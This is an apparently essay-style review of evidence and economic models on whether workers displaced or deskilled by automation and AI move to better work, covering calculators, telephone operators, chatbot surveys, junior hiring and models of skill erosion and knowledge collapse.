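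By 1987, somewhere between a fifth and a half of American elementary classes used calculators to some extent. In the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, a supporter says a calculator frees children "to think about how you go about solving the problem". Some parents and teachers feared that children would never really learn to add or divide.

Hembree and Dessart had combined 79 classroom studies the year before, and Ellington combined another 54 in 2003. Margondai and colleagues cite both reviews as evidence that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving, but about half the studies in the earlier review found no significant difference in achievement.

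The reviews also covered unaided performance. Hembree and Dessart found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons got better at pencil-and-paper work too. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington found clear gains when students could use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed but showed no sign that calculators had harmed their skills.

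Most of these students were still learning arithmetic by hand, so the reviews can't show what would happen if schools stopped teaching it. The result for fourth grade suggests that children should learn the basics first. A researcher quoted by MIT Sloan applies the same reasoning to AI, noting that schools still teach young children arithmetic because more advanced mathematics depends on it.

Teachers also decided what the children did with the time calculators saved, such as by giving another sum to a child who finished early. Researchers suggested that classes with calculators could start estimation earlier, or learn decimals before fractions.

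A calculator also leaves students to decide which calculation to do. A girl working out how much paint a wall needs must still decide to multiply its height by its width. The Turkish students who had a program like ChatGPT could leave that decision to the program too, and they did worse in the exam than students who had only books.

### Which part of a job the machine takes

Economists usually describe a job as a bundle of tasks. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane used this approach to explain why computers replaced people in some kinds of work and not others. Computers were good at routine tasks that programmers could reduce to explicit rules, such as recording transactions. Acemoglu and Restrepo added in 2019 that automation displaces people from tasks they used to do, but also gives firms a reason to invent new tasks that people do better than machines. The new tasks draw workers back in,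 an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

Reinstatement is the economist's version of redeployment, though the new tasks may go to different people than the ones who lost the old tasks. The new tasks can be better than the old. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that people doing new kinds of work earn more than others because few people have the expertise it requires. It also suggests that building factories during the Second World War helped move local workers into better-paid jobs, though this happened through government policy rather than the workers' own efforts.

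Whether people who keep their jobs move on to higher-level work depends a lot on which tasks the machine takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept those that required specialised knowledge and problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and were left with counting, weighing and filling shelves.

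| Occupation in the United States | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

These wages are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson argue that when a machine takes over the simple part of a job, fewer people are qualified to do the rest, so pay rises and employment falls. When it takes over the expert part, almost anyone can do the rest, so more people enter and pay falls.

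To test this more widely, they compared official descriptions of jobs from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They judged how much expertise a task required by whether its description used rare words specific to a field. This measure is crude, but it predicted wages. The pattern held across 303 occupations.

So some workers do move up when machines take over the dull tasks, as Eagleman hopes. But the figures track occupations rather than individual workers. There were half a million fewer accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980, and the average wage of those who remained doesn't show what happened to the others. If the lowest-paid clerks left first, the average would have risen even if nobody had moved up. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible reason for the fall in numbers, that each clerk could do so much that firms needed fewer of them.

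Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, uses London's black cab drivers as an example of "stranded expertise". GPS can now do the expert part of their job, planning the route, and most of what remains is driving, which millions of people can do. The theory therefore predicts more drivers and lower pay, which is good for passengers and for people who could never have passed the Knowledge, but bad for drivers who spent years learning it.

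### Telephone operators

Researchers have to follow displaced workers for years to see whether they find work as good as they had before. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) did this for American telephone operators in *Answering the Call of Automation*. In 1920 an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most operators were young white women born in the United States, and the telephone company AT&T was by far the country's largest employer of women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T installed dial telephones and automatic switches in more than half of its network.

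A city usually switched to dial telephones on a single day, and similar cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare cities that had switched with cities that hadn't. They studied about 2,800 cities with populations up to 100,000, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately after a city switched, a loss of nearly 2% of the jobs held by young women of this background.

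#### The women who already had the job

Women often changed their names when they married, so it is hard to find the same woman in two censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace operators from one census to the next, ten years later, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

Operators whose city had switched were about eight percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a drop of roughly a third. The effect was limited because most operators were young and would have left anyway. Women over 25 were more likely to have made a career of the job, and the switch made them about seven points less likely to be working at all. Women of all ages who still worked were about ten points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch.

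A government survey from the time found a similar pattern among 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in jobs such as shop assistant, clerk, waitress and nurse. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

#### The women who came after them

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were about as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, but the kinds of work they did changed, as the table shows.

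| Job | Change in share of working women aged 16–20 | Change in share of working women aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Typist or secretary | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Restaurant worker | +1.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.1 points | +0.1 points |

Those in their early twenties often went into secretarial work, which paid about as well as switchboard work, while teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less. Economists would call both moves redeployment, but only the move into secretarial work comes close to meeting the premise of worth, and neither group clearly moved on to higher-level work.

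The finding that employment held steady is also uncertain. The estimated change in the share of young women with jobs was almost zero, but the margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the operators' jobs had employed only about 0.7% of the whole group. The estimate is therefore consistent with none of the lost jobs being replaced, although the growth in other occupations makes that unlikely.

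Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in those cities. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers, for example, may have wanted stenographers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. This is good evidence for reinstatement, because dial telephones did little to create the new jobs. Each one saved a business less than an hour and a half a year.

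The recovery did not happen everywhere. After the switch, employment of young women fell in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. The effects were also worse in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. Recovery seems to require growing demand for the workers whom a machine displaces.

Hardly anyone has missed the skill of working a switchboard, so the premise that a lost skill won't be needed later holds about as well here as in any other case. Older operators still suffered, because employers would no longer pay for what they knew. A 35-year-old operator who lost her career in 1930 was not helped when a girl then in primary school later became a medical secretary.

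### What people do with the time AI saves

AI has not been in use long enough for anyone to follow workers for ten years, but there is some evidence about what they do with the time it saves. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which AI chatbots were likely to be useful, including accounting, teaching and software development.

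Among those who used chatbots, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. This directly supports redeployment, but it is self-reported, and "other tasks" could mean anything from advising a client to answering more email. Only about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, or 17% where employers actively promoted chatbot use. Some of these new tasks involved checking AI output or writing rules for its use, which may be more demanding than the work it replaced, while others only involved drafting with a chatbot.

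Workers also had little saved time to spend on other work. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average time saving at about 3%, or little more than an hour in a full working week. Pay and recorded hours had not changed measurably two years after ChatGPT's release, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 2%. If workers were doing more valuable work, it had not yet measurably raised their pay.

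A minority did seem to move up. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than others to have changed occupation, and those who changed tended to move into better-paid work. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people enter jobs without some of the usual expertise. But workers ambitious enough to change occupation may also be quicker to try new tools, so chatbots may not have caused these moves.

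In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) found that developers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, did more coding and less project management after they got access to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that helps write code. This is surprising because help with coding might be expected to leave them more time for planning and managing projects. They also worked more on their own. The effects were larger for less able programmers and, according to GitHub's *Inside the research*, strongest in the first year.

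These programmers were doing more of the task that the tool had made easier. That may still have been an improvement, because many programmers would happily swap administration for exploring unfamiliar projects, which MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Beyond productivity* reports they spent more time doing. But this counts as higher-level work only if one ranks coding above managing. The study also covers the period after Copilot first became generally available, when it helped people write code. AI agents can now write whole programs, so programmers may now use their time very differently.

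### Whether young people can still get started

Workers often reach higher-level work by first doing lower-level work, which AI may now be taking over. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. An earlier version of their research put the gap at about 16%.

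The opposite happened with telephone operators, where the young adapted and the older workers lost out. The difference may be that dial telephones took away jobs in only one occupation, so young people could still enter others, whereas AI can do some of the junior work in many occupations at once.

AI may not be responsible for the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, so something else that affected the same occupations may explain it, at least up to the end of 2024. American research by Hosseini and Lichtinger suggests that AI is responsible. They found that firms adopting AI cut back on hiring juniors while keeping their senior staff, according to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026). However, they identified those firms partly from job advertisements,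 which Humlum and Vestergaard doubt are a reliable sign of chatbot use.

Evidence from other countries is inconclusive. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that the total number employed has not discernibly fallen. In Canada, hiring of young people also fell in jobs that have little to do with AI. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. AI probably accounts for some of the American gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

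If it does, the damage could go beyond the young people who can't find jobs. Brookings argues that firms now get good results from AI because their senior staff learned to judge work before AI existed. Each firm saves money by hiring fewer juniors and can hope to recruit experienced people later, but if every firm does this, there will be no experienced people to recruit. Economists have modeled when such a loss of skill outweighs the gain from the tool, but the employment figures are too recent to show whether it is happening.

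This argument also depends on firms still needing human experts in fifteen years. If AI can do senior work by then, a shortage of senior workers will matter less to firms, though people who had hoped to reach those jobs will still be disappointed.

### Whether a higher level remains

A satnav does one task, so a driver who stops planning routes can turn to nearly anything else and the satnav won't do it better. But someone who gives up drafting contracts to spend more time advising clients may find that the AI model that took over the drafting can also give advice.

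METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

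At that rate it grows roughly tenfold in a year. If the trend continued, by the autumn of 2027 models would be completing tasks that take a person a month of full-time work. Someone who starts a three-year course today to do work that AI can't do has no way of knowing whether AI will still be unable to do it when she finishes.

These figures are mostly for software tasks with answers that can be checked, and when a model succeeds half the time, someone still has to catch its failures. METR adds that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, so workers can't assume that models will remain unable to do them.

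Employers can take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to build it. AT&T took nearly a century to automate its switchboards because the operators' work was connected to almost everything else the company did, as Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Workers may therefore have more time to adjust than METR's figures suggest. But firms can use AI models without installing new cables or exchanges, and the Danish survey found that most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots within two years.

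Economists would add that even if machines are better at everything, people can still find work as long as there isn't enough machine capacity to do it all. People then do the work where the machines' advantage over them is smallest. This is a good reason to doubt that all jobs will disappear, but the new jobs may not be better, as with the teenagers who became waitresses instead of telephone operators.

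#### Choosing goals and judging results

Defenders of AI can reply that people will always have to decide what they want and whether they have got it. On this view, higher-level work is what a client does, or a manager with very able staff. Margondai and colleagues similarly argue that people should move from producing work to specifying what AI should do and checking the results, though they admit that this shift is "barely visible" in labour-market data so far.

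Such work could pay well, according to one economic argument. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) includes a model in which AI helps people with their tasks without replacing them, and the economy's output depends heavily on any tasks that too few people can do. If AI produced far more reports and designs than anyone could check, good checkers would be scarce and valuable.

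Choosing goals may not fill much of the time that AI frees, however. The driver decides to visit her sister, a more important decision than whether to take the ring road, but she already made decisions like that when she used a paper map. Now that her phone chooses the route, she has no more of these higher-level decisions to make than before. Similarly, a company needs only so many people to decide what it should do, and a clerk whose work AI has taken over won't necessarily be one of them.

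Judging results takes skill as well as time. Brookings describes an experiment in which management consultants used AI on a problem it couldn't solve. They did about 19 percentage points worse than consultants without AI because they followed confident but wrong answers. A current model might well solve that problem. Its users would then get less practice at catching mistakes because there would be fewer to catch, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described in 1983.

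Theoretical computer scientists are already dealing with this, as AI is now used for research itself. STOC, one of their leading conferences, has introduced experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each can submit no more than five papers, their names and submissions are public, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Even with the limit, the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

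The rules require only that somebody understands the result, not that the author could have found the proof without AI, which a video can't show. This gives researchers a reason to put some of the effort they have saved into understanding their own papers. Teachers did something similar when they let pupils use calculators and gave them something harder to think about. The requirement works because the conference can turn down a paper. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, describes a similar proposal from a group of academics in the field, who want hiring committees to look at no more than three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

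## Economic models of when lost skill outweighs the gain

A firm that gets good work from an employee using AI has less reason than a conference to care what the employee understands, at least until the loss of skill costs it money. Economists and management researchers have recently modeled when that happens. Most of their numbers are illustrative, so the models can't predict how much skill anyone will lose. But they do show the conditions under which the loss outweighs the gain, which often depend on who decides how much AI to use.

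### One worker with one skill

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, imagine a worker whose manager decides how much of the job to hand to AI. The worker's output at any moment is

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

and the worker's skill changes at the rate

κS̄(1 − u) − κS.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| u | How much of the work goes to AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all) | The manager's choice |
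| S | The worker's current skill, which equals output without AI | 1 at the start |
| S̄ | The highest skill the worker can reach | 1 |
| α | What the AI adds regardless of who uses it | 1 |
| β | How much the AI's contribution depends on the user's skill | 1 |
| γ | How quickly the benefit shrinks as AI takes on less suitable tasks | 1 |
| κ | How fast the worker learns and forgets, per year | 0.3 |
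| δ | How heavily the manager discounts the future, per year | 0.1 |

In the formula for output, (1 − u)S is what the worker produces without AI, and the rest comes from using it. In the formula for skill, practice raises skill towards its maximum, while relying on AI lets it fade. If u stays the same for long enough, skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so someone who hands half the work to AI ends up with half the skill they could have had.

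The easiest case to follow is β = 1, where an expert and a novice gain the same amount from the tool and output simplifies to S + αu − γu². Suppose the manager knows exactly how skill will fade. Handing a little more work to AI adds 1 − 2u of output per unit of use. This gain shrinks as u rises because the manager hands over the most suitable tasks first.

The drawback of using AI is lost practice. A unit of skill produces one unit of output a year, but it fades by 30% a year and the manager discounts future output by another 10% a year, so it is worth 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 2.5, today. Each unit of AI use slows the growth of skill by 0.3 a year, which reduces the value of future output by 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75. The manager should stop increasing AI use when 1 − 2u equals 0.75, which is when u is 0.125, or an eighth of the work.

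Output immediately rises from 1 to about 1.11. But skill then gradually declines to 0.875, and output falls below its original level after almost seven years, eventually settling at about 0.98. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss, a long-run outcome in which a worker with the tool produces less than before adopting it because skill has eroded.

The manager foresees all this and adopts the tool anyway, because the gains arrive first. Valued at the time of adoption, the extra output of the first seven years is worth about 0.21, and all the later losses about 0.06. The total value of the worker's output is about 10.16 with AI and 10 without. A manager who cared as much about the distant future as about the present wouldn't use this tool.

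The table compares it with a better tool, for which α is 1.5.

| | No AI | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work given to AI | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Output just after adoption | 1 | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| Long-run output with AI | 1 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Long-run output if the AI then disappears | 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Total discounted value | 10 | 10.16 | 11.41 |

The worker with the better tool loses three times as much skill and still produces more in the long run. With these numbers, a manager won't adopt a tool whose α is below 0.75, and a tool whose α is above 1.25 raises output permanently. Tools in between lower long-run output, because they are good enough to adopt but don't make up for the lost skill. Someone whose unaided performance falls a lot therefore isn't necessarily worse off, provided the tool keeps working.

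### When the manager and the worker want different things

In this model, workers who choose how much to use AI can't end up worse off overall, because they could have refused the tool. This assumes that they foresee the loss of skill, which real people may not do. For example, the Turkish students who copied answers from GPT-4 didn't think they had learned any less.

Lost skill is more likely to outweigh the gain when someone else decides whether a worker uses the technology. Caosun and Aral say a worker is in the "augmentation trap" if AI leaves the worker with lower lifetime welfare than they would have had without it. The driver chose to navigate with her phone, but a delivery driver whose employer dictates every turn could be in the trap.

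Lost skill can outweigh the gain when an impatient manager decides how much AI to use. Caosun and Aral suggest that a manager who expects to stay three years might discount the future by about 33% a year. With the first tool in the table, this manager would set AI use at 0.26 instead of 0.125, and long-run output would fall to about 0.93. For a worker who discounts by only 10%, the total value would be 9.97, slightly less than the 10 available without AI. In Caosun and Aral's own example, where the tool rewards skill more, the impatient manager also uses nearly twice as much AI as the worker would choose.

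Even a patient manager may ignore a skill's value to the worker outside the job, where it may help them get hired elsewhere, pursue a side project or understand things independently. In the first example, the worker is better off without AI if these outside benefits are worth more than about a sixth of what the skill produces at work. That threshold seems easy to reach for a programmer in a city full of employers, but hard for someone whose expertise is useful to only one firm.

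*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole organisations, which lose some of their ability to adapt as their skilled staff dwindle. In every calibration without apprenticeships, the manager's savings are more than ten times the measurable cost. The rest of the cost falls later and doesn't appear in any account the manager sees, so the manager isn't making a mistake.

The worst outcomes in Caosun and Aral's model come from tools that help unskilled workers much more than skilled ones. Unskilled workers then rely heavily on the tool, which keeps them unskilled, while experts mostly ignore it and keep improving. In one example with a maximum skill of 5, workers who start below about 1.67 eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach 5. If that is right, it matters a great deal when trainees first get the tool. A manager who plans over a slightly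 shorter period could shift a trainee from one path to the other.

### What the equations leave out

In Caosun and Aral's model, the worker has only one skill and no other use for the effort that AI saves. People who believe in adaptation reject this assumption, so the model can't count as evidence against them. It describes what happens if they are wrong and workers can't put the saved effort to other use.

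Workers may not need to do much with the effort they save to make up for the lost skill. In the first example, long-run output is about 1.6% below its original level, so the loss would disappear if the worker used the saved effort for other work worth 2% of the original output each year. Caosun and Aral accept that a programmer who loses fluency in a language might get better at designing systems or judging AI output, and that such gains could outweigh the loss. Data would have to show whether workers make these gains, and the Danish workers who moved on to other tasks hadn't seen any measurable rise in pay.

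The tool doesn't improve in the model either. In the example, the loss would vanish if α rose from 1 to more than 1.25, which seems plausible given how fast AI is improving. Caosun and Aral point out that users may also become less attentive as they grow used to a tool, so their skill adds less to the result. If AI becomes good enough to do the whole job, the extra output counts as the worker's in the equations, but a real firm could keep the output and dismiss the worker.

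The weakest assumption may be that skill falls in proportion to lost practice. Airline pilots leave most of their flying to the autopilot, so the model implies they should have lost most of their hand-flying skill. The pilots in the NASA simulator hadn't, although they were much worse at keeping track of the flight without a computer. If a little regular practice preserves most of a skill, a manager can hand over a lot of work with little long-run loss. Caosun and Aral say their results hold if people learn and forget at different speeds, but that doesn't address this problem.

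They also rule out AI that teaches, as it did in some of the learning experiments, in which case there need be no trade-off.

Still, a different model gives the same basic result. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model people who choose how hard to work and whose future skill depends on that effort. More help from AI can lower long-run productivity, because people try less and so learn less. They also find that productivity can fall without any loss of skill. If AI gives better answers when it works but fails as often as before, people may put in so much less effort that the failures lower productivity by more than the better answers raise it.

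### Keeping workers for when the AI fails

In Caosun and Aral's model, the tool never breaks down. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails, leaving them to do the job alone. They cite Google, where AI generates about three quarters of new code and engineers approve it. In their model, involving a worker more closely lowers output today, so the firm does it only to have someone who can take over if the AI fails later.

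If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and whose skill is cheapest to build. It gives less practice as the AI becomes more reliable. Making the AI better at the tasks it already completes doesn't change the amount of practice, because a worker's skill matters only when the AI fails.

An example from Singh and colleagues illustrates Bainbridge's irony with numbers. At the learning and forgetting rates it uses, workers whose AI fails 45% of the time keep their skill if about 57% of the work passes through them. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, about 92% of the work has to pass through them. A firm would have to give up most of the benefit of a very reliable system to keep its staff ready for rare failures, and the more reliable the system is, the less reason the firm has to do so.

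This may change if workers can switch jobs. If firms pay standard wages, they can compete for staff by offering work that builds skill, and they may give the most practice to their best workers, for whom extra skill is worth the most. This could protect experts from the augmentation trap, but it does little for beginners.

The model also assumes that the firm always knows when the AI has failed, so it doesn't cover wrong answers that look right.

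### Whom beginners learn from

A firm may also lose skills because it stops passing them on. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn by working beside experts and later become as skilled as the expert who taught them. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning experts can't fully write it down. The best experts each take on several beginners, so good practice spreads and the economy grows.

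Now suppose machines take over some of the beginners' tasks. Output rises at once because the machines are more productive. But the best experts need fewer beginners, and the beginners they turn away go to work for weaker experts, learn less, and later become weaker teachers themselves. In Ide's illustration, output immediately rises by about 68%. It then grows by about 10% per period instead of 30%, and after three periods it is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. Ide sets the discount rate as if each period lasted a decade, so this takes about thirty years.

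In the model, beginners would gladly pay to learn from the best experts, but they have no money and can't borrow against their future knowledge. They can offer only their work, for little or no wage, and automation makes that work less valuable. The experts therefore ignore much of the benefit their teaching would bring to later generations. If society gives enough weight to those generations, automation lowers overall welfare.

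This can happen even if every beginner still finds a job. Employment figures therefore can't confirm or rule out Ide's mechanism, which depends on where young people work and who teaches them. Nobody has yet tracked these things for AI, but similar evidence exists for other causes. Economists who graduate when few universities are hiring tend to start at lower-ranked ones and publish less for years afterwards.

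Automation could instead lead the best experts to take on more beginners in total, if it frees enough of their time for each to run more projects. New tasks for beginners would also help. Ide thinks early evidence on AI and junior hiring fits the pessimistic case better. Ide also mentions, but doesn't model, the possibility that AI itself could teach tacit knowledge.

### When shared knowledge runs down

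The most alarming model concerns the knowledge people share. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general and personal knowledge. An investor, for example, needs to know about shares and bonds, and also how soon she will need the money. In the model, personal knowledge is useless without general knowledge.

When people work out how to solve their own problems, they also learn things that could help others. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and learns something other programmers could use. But her contribution to what everyone knows is tiny, and she gains almost nothing from it, so she makes the effort only to solve her own problem. When AI can solve it for her, she makes less effort, and everyone else loses her contribution.

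General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the stock of shared knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues calculate next period's stock, X′, from

1/X′ = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

where E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much each unit of effort adds to shared knowledge, and Σ² is how much the world changes. Without enough effort, X shrinks. General knowledge also makes personal effort more worthwhile, so as it shrinks, people try even less.

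#### The conditions for collapse

This spiral can reduce shared knowledge to zero only if effort is very sensitive to its rewards. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by 4%. Suppose that shared knowledge is already scarce and falls to a hundredth of its level. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a ten-thousandth. With an elasticity of 5, actual effort falls to a hundred-thousandth, which is too little, so knowledge continues to fall.

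When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI's personal advice is. If accuracy is below a certain threshold, a community keeps its shared knowledge only if it starts with enough of it, and more accurate advice raises the amount needed. If accuracy is above the threshold, shared knowledge disappears however much the community starts with. When the elasticity is below 4, shared knowledge does not disappear in these ways, but more accurate advice still reduces it.

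The figure of 4 depends on the model's equations. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let contributions to shared knowledge fall more slowly than effort does. If halving effort reduced contributions by only about 30%, the elasticity would have to exceed 8 before knowledge could collapse.

#### A limit on accuracy

In this model, people's long-run welfare is highest when AI is moderately accurate. Up to that point, better advice helps them more than the loss of shared knowledge hurts them. Beyond it, further improvement helps little because the advice is already good, and each further loss of shared knowledge does more harm because that knowledge has become scarce.

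Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who adds noise to the AI's advice. Under the best policy, the regulator first blocks all advice until shared knowledge has recovered, then permanently allows it with its accuracy capped at the optimal level. A community that still has plenty of shared knowledge can skip the first phase. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes this as a temporary moratorium followed by a cap, and adds that other ways of reducing reliance on AI may work too.

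A government seems unlikely to make medical advice worse on purpose, especially when nobody knows what the best level is. Helping people share what they learn is another, more attractive remedy in the model. Better sharing always raises welfare in the baseline model and makes collapse less likely.

#### Whether AI can supply the knowledge

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the proposed limit as politically infeasible and objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension, noting that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs. Shared knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. But they hold the rate of AI discovery fixed while the advice improves. The same models are getting better at both discovery and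 advice, and the discoveries might grow fast enough to make up for the lost human effort.

It also matters whether people need to have the general knowledge themselves. The driver's phone contains both the map and her route, so she can follow good directions even if she knows very little about the city. Somebody still has to find out when a bridge closes, but it doesn't have to be her.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Real communities include older experts who maintain knowledge for their apprentices, their reputation or the next generation. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped raise children after they could no longer have their own. AI that solves a novice's problems doesn't remove an older expert's reason for teaching. If even a few such people keep adding to shared knowledge,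 that knowledge can't fall to zero.

This is a good objection to total collapse, and it follows from Acemoglu and colleagues' own mathematics, since a steady human contribution has the same effect as a steady flow of AI discoveries. It doesn't rule out a large decline. Grandmothers had to learn their skills when they were young, so if Ide is right that beginners may learn from weaker teachers, there could be fewer experts of this kind in thirty years. Robbins wants to create senior posts for checking and correcting AI output, but these would help only while there were people qualified to fill them.

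In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer accepts the mechanism and thinks the danger is greater than the model implies. Fetzer argues that financial and data markets profit from predicting what individuals will do, so they reward personal recommendations and pay little for checking claims or building common knowledge. This is plausible, but Fetzer does not estimate how large these incentives are. Fetzer proposes public institutions that let people audit and contest claims, and that share knowledge while limiting the sharing of personal data. The proposal resembles the better sharing that Acemoglu and colleagues already favour.

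### Which numbers anyone has measured

Researchers have measured some of the outcomes these models describe, such as the fall in junior employment, but very few of the quantities that determine them. Caosun and Aral say that neither α nor β is "directly observable". They suggest looking at who uses a tool most, because a tool used mostly by experts probably rewards skill, while one used mostly by beginners probably replaces it. That could help a firm guess which kind of tool it has, but it wouldn't show whether α is 1 or 1.5, and in the example that difference determines whether the long-run result is a loss or a gain.

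The speed of forgetting is better known, though mostly for other skills. In the example, a worker who stopped practising would lose half their skill in about 2.3 years, more than four times as long as the large review found for accuracy in movement skills. Faster forgetting makes steady-state loss less likely in the model, because the manager feels the loss from forgetting sooner and has more reason to avoid it. With the review's figure, the range of α that produces steady-state loss narrows from 0.75–1.25 to about 0.93–1.07.

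Acemoglu and colleagues don't fit their model to data. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that the possibility of collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. It cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The fall fits the first step of the argument, that people contribute less when AI solves their problems. It doesn't show that programmers know less, since many of the missing questions may have had good answers already.

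The long-run effects are just as uncertain. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models how AI might change people's general reasoning over a lifetime. It describes irreversible decline as "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

Firms could collect some of the missing data by randomly assigning workers to use AI more or less heavily and testing them without it at the start and every six months, as Caosun and Aral propose. To test the argument that people adapt, researchers would also need to record what else the workers had learned to do.

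## Whether work and life lose meaning when skills are no longer needed

We could know everything workers had learned and still not know whether they thought their work was worth doing. When a machine takes over a skill, a person may lose the ability to do the task, as the driver did with planning routes. She may also find that nobody needs her to do it, even if she is as skilled as ever, as with London cab drivers whose passengers now have GPS.

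Most of the evidence on whether people adapt concerns the loss of an ability. Keener hearing or a short refresher course can make up for something a person can't do, but neither makes other people need her. The premise that a skill won't be needed again should reassure someone who fears being stranded without it, but it is bad news for someone who spent twenty years getting good at it and wants it to matter.

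### What a skilled person notices

The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Sean Dorrance Kelly used GPS as an example of lost meaning in *All Things Shining* (2011). A discussion of the book on the Christian website The Two Cities quotes their argument that the struggle to find the way makes people sensitive to landmarks, wind direction and the height of the sun. A navigator cares about these things because she needs them. With GPS she no longer does, so she stops noticing them, and Dreyfus and Kelly conclude that she becomes "an automated device the GPS can use to arrive at its destination".

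Their model of a skilled person is the nineteenth-century wheelwright, who saw differences between pieces of timber that an untrained eye would miss and changed his plans to suit each piece. First Things' *Concealed technology* describes how the philosopher Albert Borgmann drew a similar lesson from George Sturt's book *The Wheelwright's Shop*. Sturt's craftsmen paid attention to how the wood ripened and seasoned. Machines could cut it at any time, even at what Sturt called the "wrong time", so nobody had to pay attention any more. A book excerpt published by Mars Hill Audio adds that people who pursue a skill in depth may "begin to care viscerally about quality".

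If this is right, the worth premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. The driver would have to use her freed attention for something that gives her as much to care about as navigating did, and a podcast she half listens to probably wouldn't.

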